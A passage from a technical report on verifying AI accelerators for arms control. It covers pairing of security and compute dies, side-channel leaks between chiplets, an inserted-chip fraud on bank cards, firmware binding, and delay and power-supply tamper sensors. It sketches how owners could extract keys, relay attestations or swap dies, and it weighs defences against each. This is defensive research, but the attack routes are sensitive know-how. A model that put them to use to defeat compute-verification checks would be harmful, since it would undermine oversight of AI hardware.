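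AMD's reply to BadFuse was similar, even though software attacks are within scope. According to Shen and Qin, AMD said no action was necessary because an attacker would first have to exploit a vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed. That shouldn't reassure a verifier much if the affected processors are still in service and their owner wants to exploit both vulnerabilities.

Researchers who build on these products adopt the same limits. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving facts about how someone trained or ran an AI model, relies on Nvidia's H100 hardware being trustworthy and explicitly excludes physical attacks, including swapping one graphics chip for another.

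Hardware designed to resist physical attack has a better public record. Petrie and Aarne count four devices, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers broke an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne don't know how well the current devices would withstand an attack by a state. Attackers can take keys cheaply from commercial TEEs, which have little physical protection, but taking them from a well-defended security die would probably be harder.

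### Observing one die from another

An attacker might be able to use another die in the same package to extract the key without opening the package. Circuits draw slightly different amounts of power depending on the data they process, and an attacker who measures these differences over many operations can sometimes work out a secret key. Such leaks are called side channels. Researchers have shown that one chip can be used to observe another on the same circuit board through their shared power supply.

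*Spying Across Chiplets* (Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether a die with a radio antenna or similar component could recover a secret key from its neighbour's electrical activity. In the simulation, one die contained a small circuit that performs one step of a standard cipher with an 8-bit key. A second die, across a 20-micrometre air gap, picked up the first die's electrical activity through a metal plate or a wire. The signal was distorted, but 256 runs were enough to recover the key.

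The paper's model simplifies the materials and wiring. It also leaves out the capacitors that chip designers use to smooth the power supply, and these would reduce the leak. The paper therefore concludes only that some signal can escape, and advises caution about its strength. The key was also only 8 bits long, so it had just 256 possible values. An attacker could recover a longer key piece by piece, but a real die would have many other circuits switching at the same time, which would make this harder.

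In an accelerator, the likely observer is the compute die or a memory stack. The owner can choose the compute die's software but can't add an antenna to it, so the attack would need help from whoever designed or made the neighbouring die. States should be wary of having one state audit the security die while another makes everything around it. Placing the security die close to the memory stacks makes it harder to heat alone, but also puts it closer to possible observers.

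A separately smoothed power supply for the security die would help protect its signing key, as would signing circuits that mix random numbers into each calculation so that their power use reveals less about the key. Limiting how often the die signs would not help much, because even one attestation a minute gives an observer 525,600 signatures a year.

An owner could also observe the dies from outside. In *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (2024), Deric, Mitard and colleagues used a laser to read signals in a commercial programmable chip made of several dies on an interposer. They found that the circuits that drive the interposer's wires were easier to read than circuits inside a die. They also evaluated sensors meant to detect a probe by the delay it adds to a signal. Even at full power, the laser changed the delay by less than one trillionth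 of a second, too little for the sensors to protect against it.

This test used real hardware, so it deserves more weight than the simulation. It shows that designers should treat the wires between dies as exposed, but not that anyone can read a well-protected key. A security die should never send its key across those wires, even during assembly, and designers should encrypt any secret that has to cross them.

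### The payment card with two chips

Criminals have defeated a security chip by keeping the genuine chip and adding a second one. *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results* (Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues, 2015) examines the evidence for a French court case. The criminals took the chips from stolen bank cards and stacked a second chip on each, between the genuine chip and the shop's payment terminal.

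The genuine chip still held the bank's secret key and did all the cryptography. The added chip passed most messages through unchanged. But when the terminal requested a PIN check, the added chip returned "correct" whatever the customer had typed. The terminal could not determine where that response came from, because nothing authenticated it.

The fraud involved about 40 cards and some 7,000 transactions, with losses of just under €600,000, or about €15,000 per card. The cards appeared in 2011, about a year after researchers at the University of Cambridge published the underlying weakness and demonstrated it with much bulkier equipment. The altered chips were thicker than normal, so the cards were a little awkward to insert, but shops accepted the cards.

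An attacker could use the same approach on an accelerator without learning a device key. A piece of silicon between the security die and the compute die could alter what the security die receives, and the security die would then sign a false report with its genuine key.

Putting an extra chip into an accelerator would be much harder than putting one into a bank card. A card has a handful of contacts and handles short messages, whereas a security die may have thousands of micro-bumps and a fast stream of data. The attacker would have to separate the two dies and make two new sets of joints, which would probably ruin some packages. But if a design reports the accelerator's activity over a few slow, unprotected wires, the attack would be closer to the one on a bank card, because the attacker would have to intercept only those wires. Authenticating every message between the dies would expose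 the added chip if it altered any of them.

### What a verifier can notice

The most useful sign of a stolen key is that one identity appears twice. If the owner declares 16,000 accelerators, the verifier can require 16,000 different registered keys, so the owner can't use one stolen key to sign for several declared machines. The verifier can also require each die to number its signatures. If a copy and the original both sign without coordinating, the same number will appear twice.

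An owner can avoid these traps. All the verifier's messages pass through the owner's network, so the owner can send every challenge for a given key to one signing computer, which keeps the numbering in order. An owner who destroys a die while extracting its key, and then uses that key only to sign for the same accelerator, creates no duplicate.

Inspectors on site could do more. They could disconnect a randomly chosen accelerator from the network, connect to it directly and ask it to sign. An accelerator that relied on a distant signing computer would fail. If 160 of the 16,000 accelerators had no working key of their own, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* would be approximately

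1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which reaches 95 percent with a sample of 300. A counterfeit with an extracted key inside the package would still pass.

Late answers can reveal a relay, but only if the signing time is short and steady. Sakurai cites measurements of about 550 milliseconds for a statement from a TPM, a security chip found on many circuit boards. If a security die were as slow and its signing time varied by 5 percent, the variation would be about 27 milliseconds, long enough for light to travel to a computer 4,000 kilometres away and back. Designers could avoid the problem by having the die first return a quick response, which the verifier times, and then sign a record of the exchange. Timing doesn't help against an extracted key, because the attacker can hold it in the same building and may sign faster than the genuine die.

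Verifiers can also check where a registered device is supposed to be. Since the 2025 attacks, several projects have tried to show that a processor belongs to an organisation that will protect it. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Sakurai's system does something similar for several vendors' processors and adds only about 5 milliseconds to a check. Neither helps directly here, because both assume the owner is trustworthy, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines.

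The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Sakurai also describes, is closer to what states would need. Several independent organisations jointly keep a register of where each chip is, and nobody can delete past entries. Adding a machine requires a majority vote and costly evidence, such as members witnessing it in person. Sakurai counts this as a drawback for ordinary businesses. It may be worth the expense for states that don't trust each other, because they would have grounds to ask for an explanation if an accelerator responded from an unexpected site.

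If a verifier suspects that someone has stolen a key, it can revoke the key by adding it to a list that everyone checks. Sakurai found that checking such a list took less than a millisecond. The list should also include accelerators that have broken down or been retired by their owners, because their security dies may still work and could answer for an unregistered machine. After an attack like BadFuse, the verifier has to revoke the chip's identity. Raising the minimum firmware version is not enough, because the attacker can sign as any version.

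Someone also has to decide when there is enough evidence to revoke a key. In a fail-closed design, revocation may stop an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars, and a rival could misuse that power. Requiring several states to agree would make misuse harder but would leave a stolen key valid for longer. If an extraction leaves no trace, which KU Leuven says is possible with Battering RAM, they may never have a reason to revoke the key. Revocation also has little effect on a state that has openly left the agreement, unless its compute dies cannot run without a security die whose key is still valid.

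## Binding the two dies with keys

If a compute die will run with any security die, or with none, an overt attacker who has removed the original faces no further obstacle. Binding is any measure that makes two dies work or attest only with each other. The most direct form is pairing. The factory gives each die a way to recognise the other, and each die checks for the other every time it starts.

### A pairing protocol

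Suppose the compute die has the secret key *sk*(C) and the public key *pk*(C), and the security die has *sk*(S) and *pk*(S). Pairing could then take five steps.

1. Each die generates its own pair of keys, as the security die already does for attestation.
2. After assembly, the dies exchange public keys over the package's wiring. Inspectors read both keys and compare *pk*(S) with the key they recorded when they tested the security die before assembly.
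3. The compute die burns a 256-bit fingerprint of *pk*(S) into fuses, then blows one more fuse to prevent later changes. The security die does the same with *pk*(C). The states enter the two keys in their registers as a pair.
4. At every start, each die sends the other a fresh random number, *c*(C) or *c*(S). The security die returns Sign(*sk*(S), *c*(C) ‖ *c*(S) ‖ *pk*(C) ‖ *pk*(S)), and the compute die signs the same string with *sk*(C). Each die checks its partner's signature, and checks the partner's public key against the fingerprint in its own fuses.
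5. The dies agree on a temporary session key, which encrypts and authenticates every later message. Messages carry numbers, so an attacker cannot drop, repeat or reorder them unnoticed.

| Step | Route it blocks | Route it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Each die makes its keys | Keeping a copy of a key while loading it | A sabotaged random number generator |
| The dies exchange public keys | Swapping the security die between testing and assembly | A plant that pairs a counterfeit with no inspector present |
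| The factory locks and registers the pair | Fitting a counterfeit after delivery, or moving the genuine die to another accelerator | Altering the fuses or the circuit that reads them |
| The dies exchange fresh challenges | Replaying old answers | Forwarding the challenges to the genuine die somewhere else |
| The dies encrypt the session | Swapping a die after start-up, or altering messages between the dies | False data from a compute die that the attacker controls |

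The lock is hard to undo because fuses change in only one direction. About 128 of the fingerprint's 256 bits will be 1s. An attacker who got past the lock could turn more 0s into 1s but not the reverse, so a counterfeit's fingerprint would need a 1 in each of those 128 places. A randomly chosen key has about a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of meeting that condition. The attacker would have to repair fuses or rewire the circuit that reads them, one accelerator at a time.

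If the keys are registered as a pair and both dies sign each attestation, the verifier also knows which compute die the attestation refers to. A signature from the security die alone cannot show this. An owner could still separate the dies and relay their messages over a longer link, but both dies would have to survive the separation.

Encrypting the session takes little computation for short reports but much more for bulk data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AES-GCM, a common encryption method, takes about 75 operations per byte. Encrypting the 900 gigabytes per second that an H100 exchanges with neighbouring chips would use about 3 percent of its computing power, and encrypting all its memory traffic would use about 11 percent. Dedicated circuits could reduce this load. They also warn that AES-GCM can expose its key if a number meant to be used only once is repeated, so the dies should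 agree on a new session key each time they start.

### What industry standards provide

Most of the messages for this protocol already exist in SPDM, a standard that devices inside a computer use to authenticate one another. The industry association DMTF published version 1.4 of its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) in May 2025. It became an international standard in February 2026 as part of ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

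According to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025), version 1.0 of the standard let one device attest to another, version 1.1 added mutual authentication and encrypted sessions, and version 1.4 supports signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. *Updates On SPDM Specifications* (Hilland and Henning, 2025) notes that version 1.2 deprecated an early, basic form of mutual authentication. A new design would therefore authenticate both dies while they agree on a session key, which merges steps 4 and 5. The open-source implementation libspdm includes a command for installing certificates, which a factory could use in step 3, and a heartbeat message that could reveal if the partner die disappears during a session.

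Chiplet makers are adopting the same tools. Hot Chips' *UCIe Tutorial* (2023) includes SPDM and firmware authentication in its model of a chiplet's management unit. But SPDM only establishes a partner's identity, and the designer still has to decide which partners a die will accept. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms*, an article promoting Rambus products, makes this distinction and has a main security chiplet accept or reject all the others. That arrangement fails if the owner removes the security chiplet, because the die that does the checking is then gone, so the compute die has to be able to accept or reject the security die.

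Certification is at an earlier stage. *A Protection Profile for Chiplet Systems* (ICCC, 2026), a conference talk given in September, described the drafting of a protection profile, a formal list of security requirements that laboratories can test a type of product against. The profile, which the security company Secure-IC offers for download, covers supply-chain threats and physical attacks between chiplets. The functions to be protected include remote attestation, debugging and transfer of ownership. Commercial buyers need debugging and transfer of ownership, but under an arms-control agreement an owner could use either to change what the chip will accept.

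The closest industry counterpart to a paired security die is the TPM, the circuit-board chip that records which software the main processor started. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft for public comment, deals with an attacker who inserts a device into the wires between the two chips. (The draft calls that device an interposer, which has nothing to do with the wiring layer in a package.) A small root of trust inside the processor's package derives a signing key, in simplified form, as

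*k* = *H*(*u* ‖ *f* ‖ *pk*(T)),

where *H* is a one-way function, *u* is a secret unique to the processor, *f* is a fingerprint of its start-up firmware and *pk*(T) is the TPM's public key. The processor opens an SPDM session with *k*, and the certificate for *k* records both the firmware and the TPM. A remote verifier reads the certificate and decides whether the two chips belong together.

This scheme has no locking step, so a processor still starts with an unfamiliar TPM, which the verifier then detects. That could expose a covert attacker but would not stop one who acts openly. The draft also excludes attacks that involve opening either chip's package, which an owner would have to do to replace a security die.

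### A compute die that accepts a stranger

An attacker who removes the genuine security die also removes its half of the pairing, leaving only the compute die's check. If firmware performs that check, anyone who can change the firmware can delete it. Firmware would be a convenient place for the check, since Nvidia's graphics chips reportedly already contain 10 to 40 small processors for tasks such as chip management and security, according to Petrie and Aarne.

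The normal protection is secure boot, which lets a chip run only firmware that its maker has signed. An attack like the one on the Xbox 360 can defeat it. Petrie and Aarne describe such an attack, in which a voltage glitch timed to the signature check makes a chip accept altered firmware. An attacker might also roll the firmware back to an old, flawed version, as on AMD's processors, unless the chip refuses earlier versions.

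Secure boot gives no protection if the signer cooperates with the attacker. The state that owns the accelerators may also have authority over the company that designed them, and could order it to sign firmware that omits the pairing check. Every accelerator would accept that firmware as an ordinary update. To prevent this, the compute die would have to require signatures from several states on any firmware involved in pairing.

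Giving the firmware a secret doesn't solve the problem. As the Trusted Computing Group explains, altered start-up firmware can misuse a fixed secret just as the original firmware used it. The group's draft therefore mixes the firmware's fingerprint into the key, so altered firmware gets a different key and an honest partner or verifier can notice. This doesn't stop an overt attacker, because the counterfeit security die will accept any key and the attacker no longer cares whether a verifier notices.

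The check could instead be a fixed circuit that holds the compute die in reset until it verifies the security die's signature. Updates could neither remove nor repair this circuit. In 2021, Mark Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida, proposed keeping chiplets locked until they have authenticated their surroundings (Edwards, 2021, *Chiplets may have to prove themselves for secure operation*). But such a check may end in a single yes-or-no signal, and an attacker who forces that signal to "yes" doesn't have to forge anything. A "permission to run" wire has the same weakness.

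### Making the compute die depend on the security die

With functional dependence, the compute die needs something that only the genuine security die can supply, so forcing a "yes" answer doesn't help an attacker. Petrie and Aarne discuss this approach for an enclosure with a PUF in its wall. The PUF's key could decrypt the accelerator's firmware or the tuned settings the accelerator needs to run. A security die could hold the key instead.

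They doubt that this would stop a sophisticated attacker. One decrypted copy of the firmware would unlock every accelerator, and a single disloyal employee of the chip maker could leak it. The attacker might not need the employee, since every running accelerator contains the decrypted firmware.

An obvious reply is to encrypt the firmware differently for each accelerator. This is not enough, because decryption produces the same firmware everywhere, and a compute die that accepts unencrypted firmware will run the leaked copy. The compute die must have no way to load firmware except through a decryption circuit. Suppose that the two dies in accelerator *i* agree on a random secret *k*ᵢ at pairing, and that the compute die generates a fresh number *c* at each start. The circuit then decrypts whatever it receives with the key

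*H*(*k*ᵢ ‖ *c*).

The genuine security die holds *k*ᵢ, so it can encrypt the firmware so that the circuit decrypts it correctly. A counterfeit that has the leaked firmware but not *k*ᵢ fails, because the circuit turns anything it sends into nonsense. Replaying encrypted firmware from an earlier start also fails, because *c* has changed. The attacker therefore needs both the leaked firmware and a physical attack on each compute die, either to read *k*ᵢ or to bypass the circuit.

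That is a substantial improvement, but it depends on details that a chip maker could easily get wrong. If a debugging mode loads unencrypted firmware, one leaked password may unlock every accelerator. If the factory keeps a list of the secrets, someone can steal it. If an attacker can make the random number generator repeat *c*, a recording will work again. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a scheme on an AI accelerator.

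A chip could also be made to depend on calibration data. Chips from the same factory differ slightly, so each may need its own voltage and timing settings. But an owner who has the chip can measure it again, and Petrie and Aarne count the tuning procedure, like the firmware, among the things an attacker could acquire. If retuning took an hour per chip, 20 test machines could process 16,000 chips in 800 hours, or about 33 days. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that withholding calibration data would delay a state by weeks or months. Cautious settings that worked on most chips at reduced speed would shorten that delay.

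Petrie and Aarne also propose a way to destroy an accelerator after tampering, using "antifuses", tiny connections that start open and close permanently under high voltage. A compute die could contain thousands or millions of antifuses and work only if they were in a particular configuration, so closing them throughout the chip would permanently disable it. This design leaves no secret for an employee to leak, but it requires changes throughout the compute die, and the trigger has to work before the attacker cuts off the security die.

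The compute die can also depend on a service that the security die provides continuously. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol for forming a cluster, each guarantee processor generates a session key, encrypts it with the public keys of the accelerators approved to receive its data, and sends it to them. An accelerator with a counterfeit security die could run leaked firmware but could not read its neighbours' traffic. This would isolate a few altered accelerators in a cluster of unaltered ones. It would do little against a state that had altered them all, because the state could connect them without encryption if the compute dies allowed it.

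In the protocol, each processor uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI workloads often send the same data to many accelerators. Anyone who breaks into one recipient can therefore read the sender's traffic and forge messages that appear to come from the sender. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of past traffic with their permanent keys, which would expose forgeries.

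### Research designs and what they cost

Researchers have designed several ways for chiplets to authenticate or police one another. Most of their figures come from simulation or from synthesis, in which software turns a design into logic gates and estimates their size and power. The designs deal mainly with dishonest suppliers and factories, not with an owner who attacks a finished package.

Williams and colleagues build on *2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020). Both designs put the security circuits in the interposer, making it an "active" interposer. The 2020 design checks every request for shared memory against a list of rules and blocks any that no rule allows. The team tested it in simulation on a system of 64 small processor cores and produced a full layout. Doubling the number of rules roughly doubled most of the added overhead.

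*Lightweight Authenticated Integration and In-Field Secure Operation of System-in-Package* (Ewert, Neskovic and colleagues, 2025) introduces iTrustlet, which combines a PUF with authenticated encryption. It works with a conventional root of trust to check that nobody has altered or replaced the chiplets.

In *SAFE-SiP* (2025), Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman scramble each chiplet's identifying signature using garbled circuits, a cryptographic method for computing with data while keeping it hidden. Their *AuthenTree* (2025) proposes a simpler system in which several chiplets must agree before the package accepts another.

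| Design | Evidence | Area | Power | Delay | Who or what must be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active interposer, 2020 | Simulation and layout | 9.18% more circuitry, same die size | +12.95% | Slowest signal path 1.13% longer | Interposer maker, assembler and user |
| Active interposer, 2026 | Review of the group's design studies | 18.5% less silicon in total | −3.2% | About 4% lower performance | Interposer's supply chain |
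| iTrustlet | Programmable-chip and custom-chip implementations | +1.24% and +0.49% | +1.84% and +1.2% | — | The root of trust |
| SAFE-SiP | Synthesis | +3.05% on average | +2.1% to +34% | 96–192 clock cycles | The integrator's verifying chiplet |
| AuthenTree | Simulation and synthesis | +0.48% to +2.02% | +0.13% to +1.83% | Under 1 microsecond | Enough of the integrator's chiplets |

In the 2026 row, Williams and colleagues compare their secured active interposer with an unsecured passive one. The area is smaller because the internal network and voltage regulators move into the interposer, so the savings don't mean that security adds no overhead. The 2020 comparison isolates that overhead better, because both versions use an active interposer.

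The percentages would also be much smaller on an accelerator. AuthenTree's circuit takes up about 0.007 square millimetres and SAFE-SiP's about 0.1, while a large compute die covers around 800. Semiconductor Engineering's *Cyber Threats Multiply With Commercial Chiplets* warns that a root of trust on every chiplet may be unrealistic unless the chiplets are large, and compute dies are among the largest made. Pairing therefore depends mainly on whether the chip maker is willing to change a proprietary design, and hardly on the silicon area required.

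Of these designs, the 2020 interposer relies most clearly on an honest assembler. Nabeel and colleagues require trusted assembly and a trusted operating environment, and exclude physical attacks by users. Their interposer identifies each chiplet by where it is attached, so a counterfeit in the right place would inherit the original's identity. The chiplets do not check the interposer either. Both papers present the use of unmodified chiplets as an advantage, but unmodified compute dies should also run on a plain interposer with compatible connections. The owner would have to transfer every die to the new interposer, which is physically very difficult, but no cryptographic check would prevent it.

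SAFE-SiP can tolerate a dishonest packaging plant. It describes its threat model as "zero-trust", but the final comparison runs on a trusted chiplet supplied by the integrator, the company that designs the package. For an accelerator, the integrator would probably be the chip maker, whose government might be the one being verified. SAFE-SiP stores the correct results in permanent memory and compares them with new ones at each start. If a chiplet's result has to be identical every time, an attacker who records it once could replay it from a counterfeit, unless the comparison includes a fresh challenge.

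Tashdid and colleagues point out that in SAFE-SiP a compromised integrator affects every check. AuthenTree replaces the single verifying chiplet with a vote and adds a fresh random number to each session. But a vote needs several independent voters, and an accelerator may have only two compute dies, both from the same company and running the same firmware. An attacker who could make one die accept a counterfeit could probably do the same to the other.

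### Repairing a paired accelerator

In a fail-closed design with strict pairing, the accelerator stops working if its security die fails. The manufacturer could keep using the compute dies and memory stacks if it had a re-pairing procedure, in which someone with authority signs an instruction for the compute die to accept a new security die. An attacker would need the same signed instruction to make the compute die accept a counterfeit.

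A covert attacker could report a working security die as broken, get an approved replacement, and end up with two working dies. To prevent this, the states would have to revoke the old key before approving a new pair, and preferably also watch the old die being destroyed. An overt attacker would most want the key that authorises re-pairing, which would let them fit counterfeit dies to any number of accelerators without altering any fuses. They would still have to physically replace each die.

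Several restrictions would limit the damage. Each re-pairing instruction could name one compute die and one new security die, and include a fresh number from the compute die so that it works only once. The compute die could require signatures from several states. It could also have fuses for only one spare fingerprint, which would limit it to a single re-pairing in its lifetime.

Commercial designs tend to make replacement easy. Semiconductor Engineering lists returned parts among the things a chiplet security policy must cover, and Tashdid and colleagues present it as an advantage that AuthenTree can admit a replacement chiplet without authorising the whole system again. This would be a weakness if the owner could start the procedure alone. Tehranipoor's proposal is more useful here. According to Edwards, each chiplet would record whether anyone had activated it and how long it had run,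 and a shared ledger would make the record harder to reset. A supposedly new security die with 5,000 hours of recorded use would therefore be suspect.

Firmware updates can cause the same dilemma even when nothing has broken. In the Trusted Computing Group's scheme, a new firmware version changes *f* and therefore *k*, so the processor loses access to any secret tied to the old key. The draft leaves it to others to decide how to transfer those secrets. A security die bound this way would need an authorised way to move to new firmware, and an attacker could try to use it to move to their own firmware.

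For a security die inside the package, the simplest policy may be to forbid re-pairing after delivery. Replacing such a die is so difficult that an honest owner would rarely try, and would normally replace the whole accelerator. If 1 percent of security dies failed during their service life, an owner of 16,000 accelerators would lose 160. That loss is expensive but predictable, whereas a stolen re-pairing key could put all 16,000 at risk.

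Spare security dies could reduce the loss. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on the answer that at least two of them give. They propose this mainly as a protection against hidden backdoors, but it would also keep the accelerator running after one processor failed. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that two or more failed would be

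3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 5 accelerators in 16,000. An attacker would also have to get two counterfeits accepted instead of one. The package would need room and joints for two more dies, and each would have to be paired with the compute die. Re-pairing could then be confined to the packaging plant, where a manufacturer might still replace a die that failed its tests before the final fuse was blown.

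## Making removal show

A pairing protocol proves that each die holds a secret key, but not that either die is still where the factory put it. An attacker could still put an extracted key in a counterfeit, or separate the dies and relay their messages. Both attacks disturb the physical connection between the dies, so researchers have looked for ways to make that disturbance detectable. Some designs measure the connection, and others contain parts that fail when someone tries to remove them.

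### Timing signals between dies

Signals take slightly different times to cross the wires between two dies, because no two transistors, solder joints or wires are exactly alike. *Know Time to Die* (Deric and Holcomb, 2022) uses these differences as a PUF that spans both dies. One die times the signals from its neighbour and compares the results with a baseline it stored when the package was new. It measures each wire in four steps.

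1. The neighbour sends a known pattern of 0s and 1s along the wire.
2. The receiving die samples the wire once per clock cycle. If it samples too early, it misses a change from 0 to 1 and counts an error.
3. The receiving die shifts its clock in steps of about 14.3 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and counts the errors at each step.
4. From these counts it estimates the shift at which it would miss exactly half of the changes. That shift is the wire's delay, and the estimate can be much finer than a single step.

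Temperature and irregularities in the clock affect neighbouring wires in similar ways. Deric and Holcomb therefore group the wires into pairs, called cells, and use only the difference between the two delays in each cell. The distance between two readings is

*D* = Σ |*d*ᵢ − *d*′ᵢ|,

where *d*ᵢ and *d*′ᵢ are the values for cell *i* in the first and second reading.

The test used field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a user can rearrange with software. The model tested has three dies side by side on an interposer. Amazon rents it out through its cloud service, which gave the researchers access to dozens of devices. The main results come from 20 devices with 100 readings each, and 10,000 random comparisons of each kind.

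| Comparison, using 144 cells | Average distance | Most extreme distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings of the same device | 68.3 ps | 124.0 ps (largest) |
| Readings of two different devices | 847.7 ps | 686.0 ps (smallest) |

The smallest distance between readings from different devices was more than five times the largest distance between repeat readings of one device. The circuit used less than 0.4 percent of the FPGA's logic and 288 of the 17,280 wires between two of its dies. Other makers' chiplet links already include an adjustable clock delay, so Deric and Holcomb expect the method to transfer to those links with little effort.

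MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, supported the work. MITRE's *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026) lists a patent on the method dated 23 June 2026. The patent covers taking a first reading as a baseline and using later readings to confirm that nobody has altered the chiplets or the interposer.

### What a swapped die would change

Deric and Holcomb compared whole devices instead of swapping a die, so both dies, the interposer and every solder joint were different. An attacker who replaced only the security die would leave the compute die and the interposer the same, so the figure of 686 picoseconds probably overstates the change that a swap would cause.

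The size of the overstatement depends on where the variation arises, which Deric and Holcomb investigated with three experiments. First, they moved the receiver's clock circuit to another die. The fingerprints stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.87, so the clock contributes little. Second, they sent signals through the same wires in the opposite direction. The two sets of readings were only weakly correlated, whereas they should have matched closely if the wires caused most of the variation. Third, they compared changes from 0 to 1 with changes from 1 to 0, which use the same wire but different transistors. These results were also weakly correlated. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from the transistors that send and receive the signals.

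This helps the verifier, because a new security die brings new sending transistors. But the experiments don't separate the sender's contribution from the receiver's. Suppose the sender and its solder joints account for a share *f* of the variance, and that all contributions are independent. The distance after a swap would then be about

*D*(swap) ≈ √*f* × *D*(different devices).

| Share of variance from the replaced die and its joints | Average distance after a swap | Smallest distance after a swap |
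|---|---|---|
| 100% | 848 ps | 686 ps |
| 50% | 599 ps | 485 ps |
| 25% | 424 ps | 343 ps |
| 10% | 268 ps | 217 ps |
| 3% | 147 ps | 119 ps |

If the replaced parts caused half of the variance, the smallest change would be about four times the largest repeat difference. The ranges would overlap only if those parts caused about 3 percent of the variance, which seems unlikely given how much the transistors matter. The method would probably detect an ordinary die swap, but a test on a reworked package would be much better evidence than this calculation.

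A capable attacker might build a counterfeit with an adjustable delay on each wire. Deric and Holcomb point out that the attacker would have to match the original delays without seeing the receiver's measurements. An owner who runs software on the compute die might be able to see those measurements, and could then adjust one wire at a time until the distance stopped falling. The compute die should therefore keep the delays secret and not reveal how close a failed attempt came.

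The same sensors are much less useful against someone who only wants to read the wires. *Know Time to Die* estimates that a metal probe would increase a wire's delay by about 4 percent, which the sensor should detect. But Deric, Mitard and colleagues found that a laser changes the delay too little for the sensors to protect against it. *Evaluation of Defense and Attack Strategies for Chiplet-Based Systems*, a 2025 dissertation, proposes masking the data on the wires instead.

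### Temperature, ageing and false alarms

To test the effect of heat, Deric and Holcomb filled the FPGA with circuits that waste power and warmed it by about 25 °C. The average delay rose by 24.6 picoseconds, or about 1 picosecond per degree, but the increase in individual wires ranged from 0.65 to 1.38 picoseconds per degree. If one cell contained the two extremes, a change of 50 °C would shift its value by about 37 picoseconds, while the typical difference between devices is about 6 picoseconds per cell.

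Without correction, readings of one device at very different temperatures looked almost as different as readings of two separate devices. The team removed most of this drift by measuring how strongly each wire responds to heat and correcting its reading according to the average change across all wires. An accelerator could also take its reading at the same point in every start-up, before the compute dies heat up.

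The evidence on ageing is much weaker. Deric and Holcomb held one group of wires at 0 and another at 1 between measurements, and saw no difference between the groups. But the test lasted only about three hours, at no more than 50 °C, whereas an accelerator runs for about 44,000 hours over five years, at higher temperatures. The receiving die could update its baseline as the wires age, but the baseline would then have to be in rewritable memory, and an attacker who could trigger an update might get a counterfeit accepted. Limiting the size of each update would reduce this risk, since a die swap changes the measurements more suddenly than ageing does.

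Deric and Holcomb fit normal distributions to their results and estimate error rates of about 2 in 10²⁴. That estimate is far too optimistic, because real readings evidently have more outliers than the fitted curve predicts. Their largest repeat difference, 124.0 picoseconds, is 5.7 standard deviations above the average. A normal distribution would produce a value that high about once in 170 million comparisons, but it occurred within 10,000.

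A large fleet would expose those outliers. If 16,000 accelerators each ran the check once an hour, they would make 384,000 checks a day. Even if the 10,000 comparisons were independent, finding no false alarms among them would rule out only rates above about 0.03 percent, which still allows up to about 115 false alarms a day. A second reading after each alarm would eliminate most false alarms caused by brief noise, but not those caused by ageing or by a solder joint that had cracked in normal use.

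### Sensing the shared power supply

A timing fingerprint needs signal wires between the two dies. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) uses the package's power supply instead, so the checking die can monitor a neighbour it exchanges no data with.

All the dies draw current through a shared network of metal layers, solder joints and capacitors. When one die draws a current *I* that alternates at frequency *f*, the supply voltage changes by

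*V*(*f*) = *I*(*f*) × *Z*(*f*),

where *Z* is the network's impedance. At high frequencies, *Z* depends mainly on the small structures inside the dies and the interposer, so changing those structures changes the voltage.

The checking die switches circuits on and off at a chosen frequency and measures its own supply voltage. Its sensor is a long chain of logic elements. A lower voltage slows the signal in the chain, so the distance the signal covers in one clock cycle indicates the voltage. The checking die repeats this at many frequencies and compares the results with a profile recorded earlier. Each check can use a new random selection of frequencies, switching circuits and sensors, which prevents an attacker from replaying an old result.

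To decide if two sets of readings differ, Monfared and colleagues calculate Welch's *t* at each frequency:

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂).

Here *m* is the average of each set, *s* is its standard deviation and *n* is the number of readings in it. They treat any value above 4.5 or below −4.5 as evidence of a change.

The interposer test compared two versions of the same logic loaded onto an FPGA, one using 129 connections across the interposer and the other 133. With 1,000 readings of each, the method could tell them apart. In another test, it detected a small malicious circuit in a neighbouring die, while two sets of readings from the unaltered design stayed within the threshold.

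The interposer test only emulated tampering, by changing how many connections were in use. All the connections were physically present in both versions. Nobody opened the package, melted a joint or replaced a die. Real rework would probably have a larger effect than four extra connections, because it changes the solder, the resin and a whole die. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) cites an experiment in which almost any probing, polishing or scratching of a chiplet altered the impedance.

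Distinguishing tampering from harmless changes will be harder. For a given shift in the average, *t* grows with the square root of the number of readings. With 1,000 readings in each set, a shift of one-fifth of a standard deviation is enough for *t* to reach 4.5. With 100,000 readings, one-fiftieth is enough, so a slight change in temperature could raise an alarm. Monfared and colleagues tested one type of FPGA and reported no experiments on temperature or ageing. An accelerator's compute dies also draw far more power than an FPGA, and the amount changes constantly, so the check would probably have to run while they are idle.

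Monfared and colleagues note that such sensors could also let one die spy on another's activity, which is a reason to keep the sensors' raw readings away from the owner's software.

### A fingerprint in the interposer

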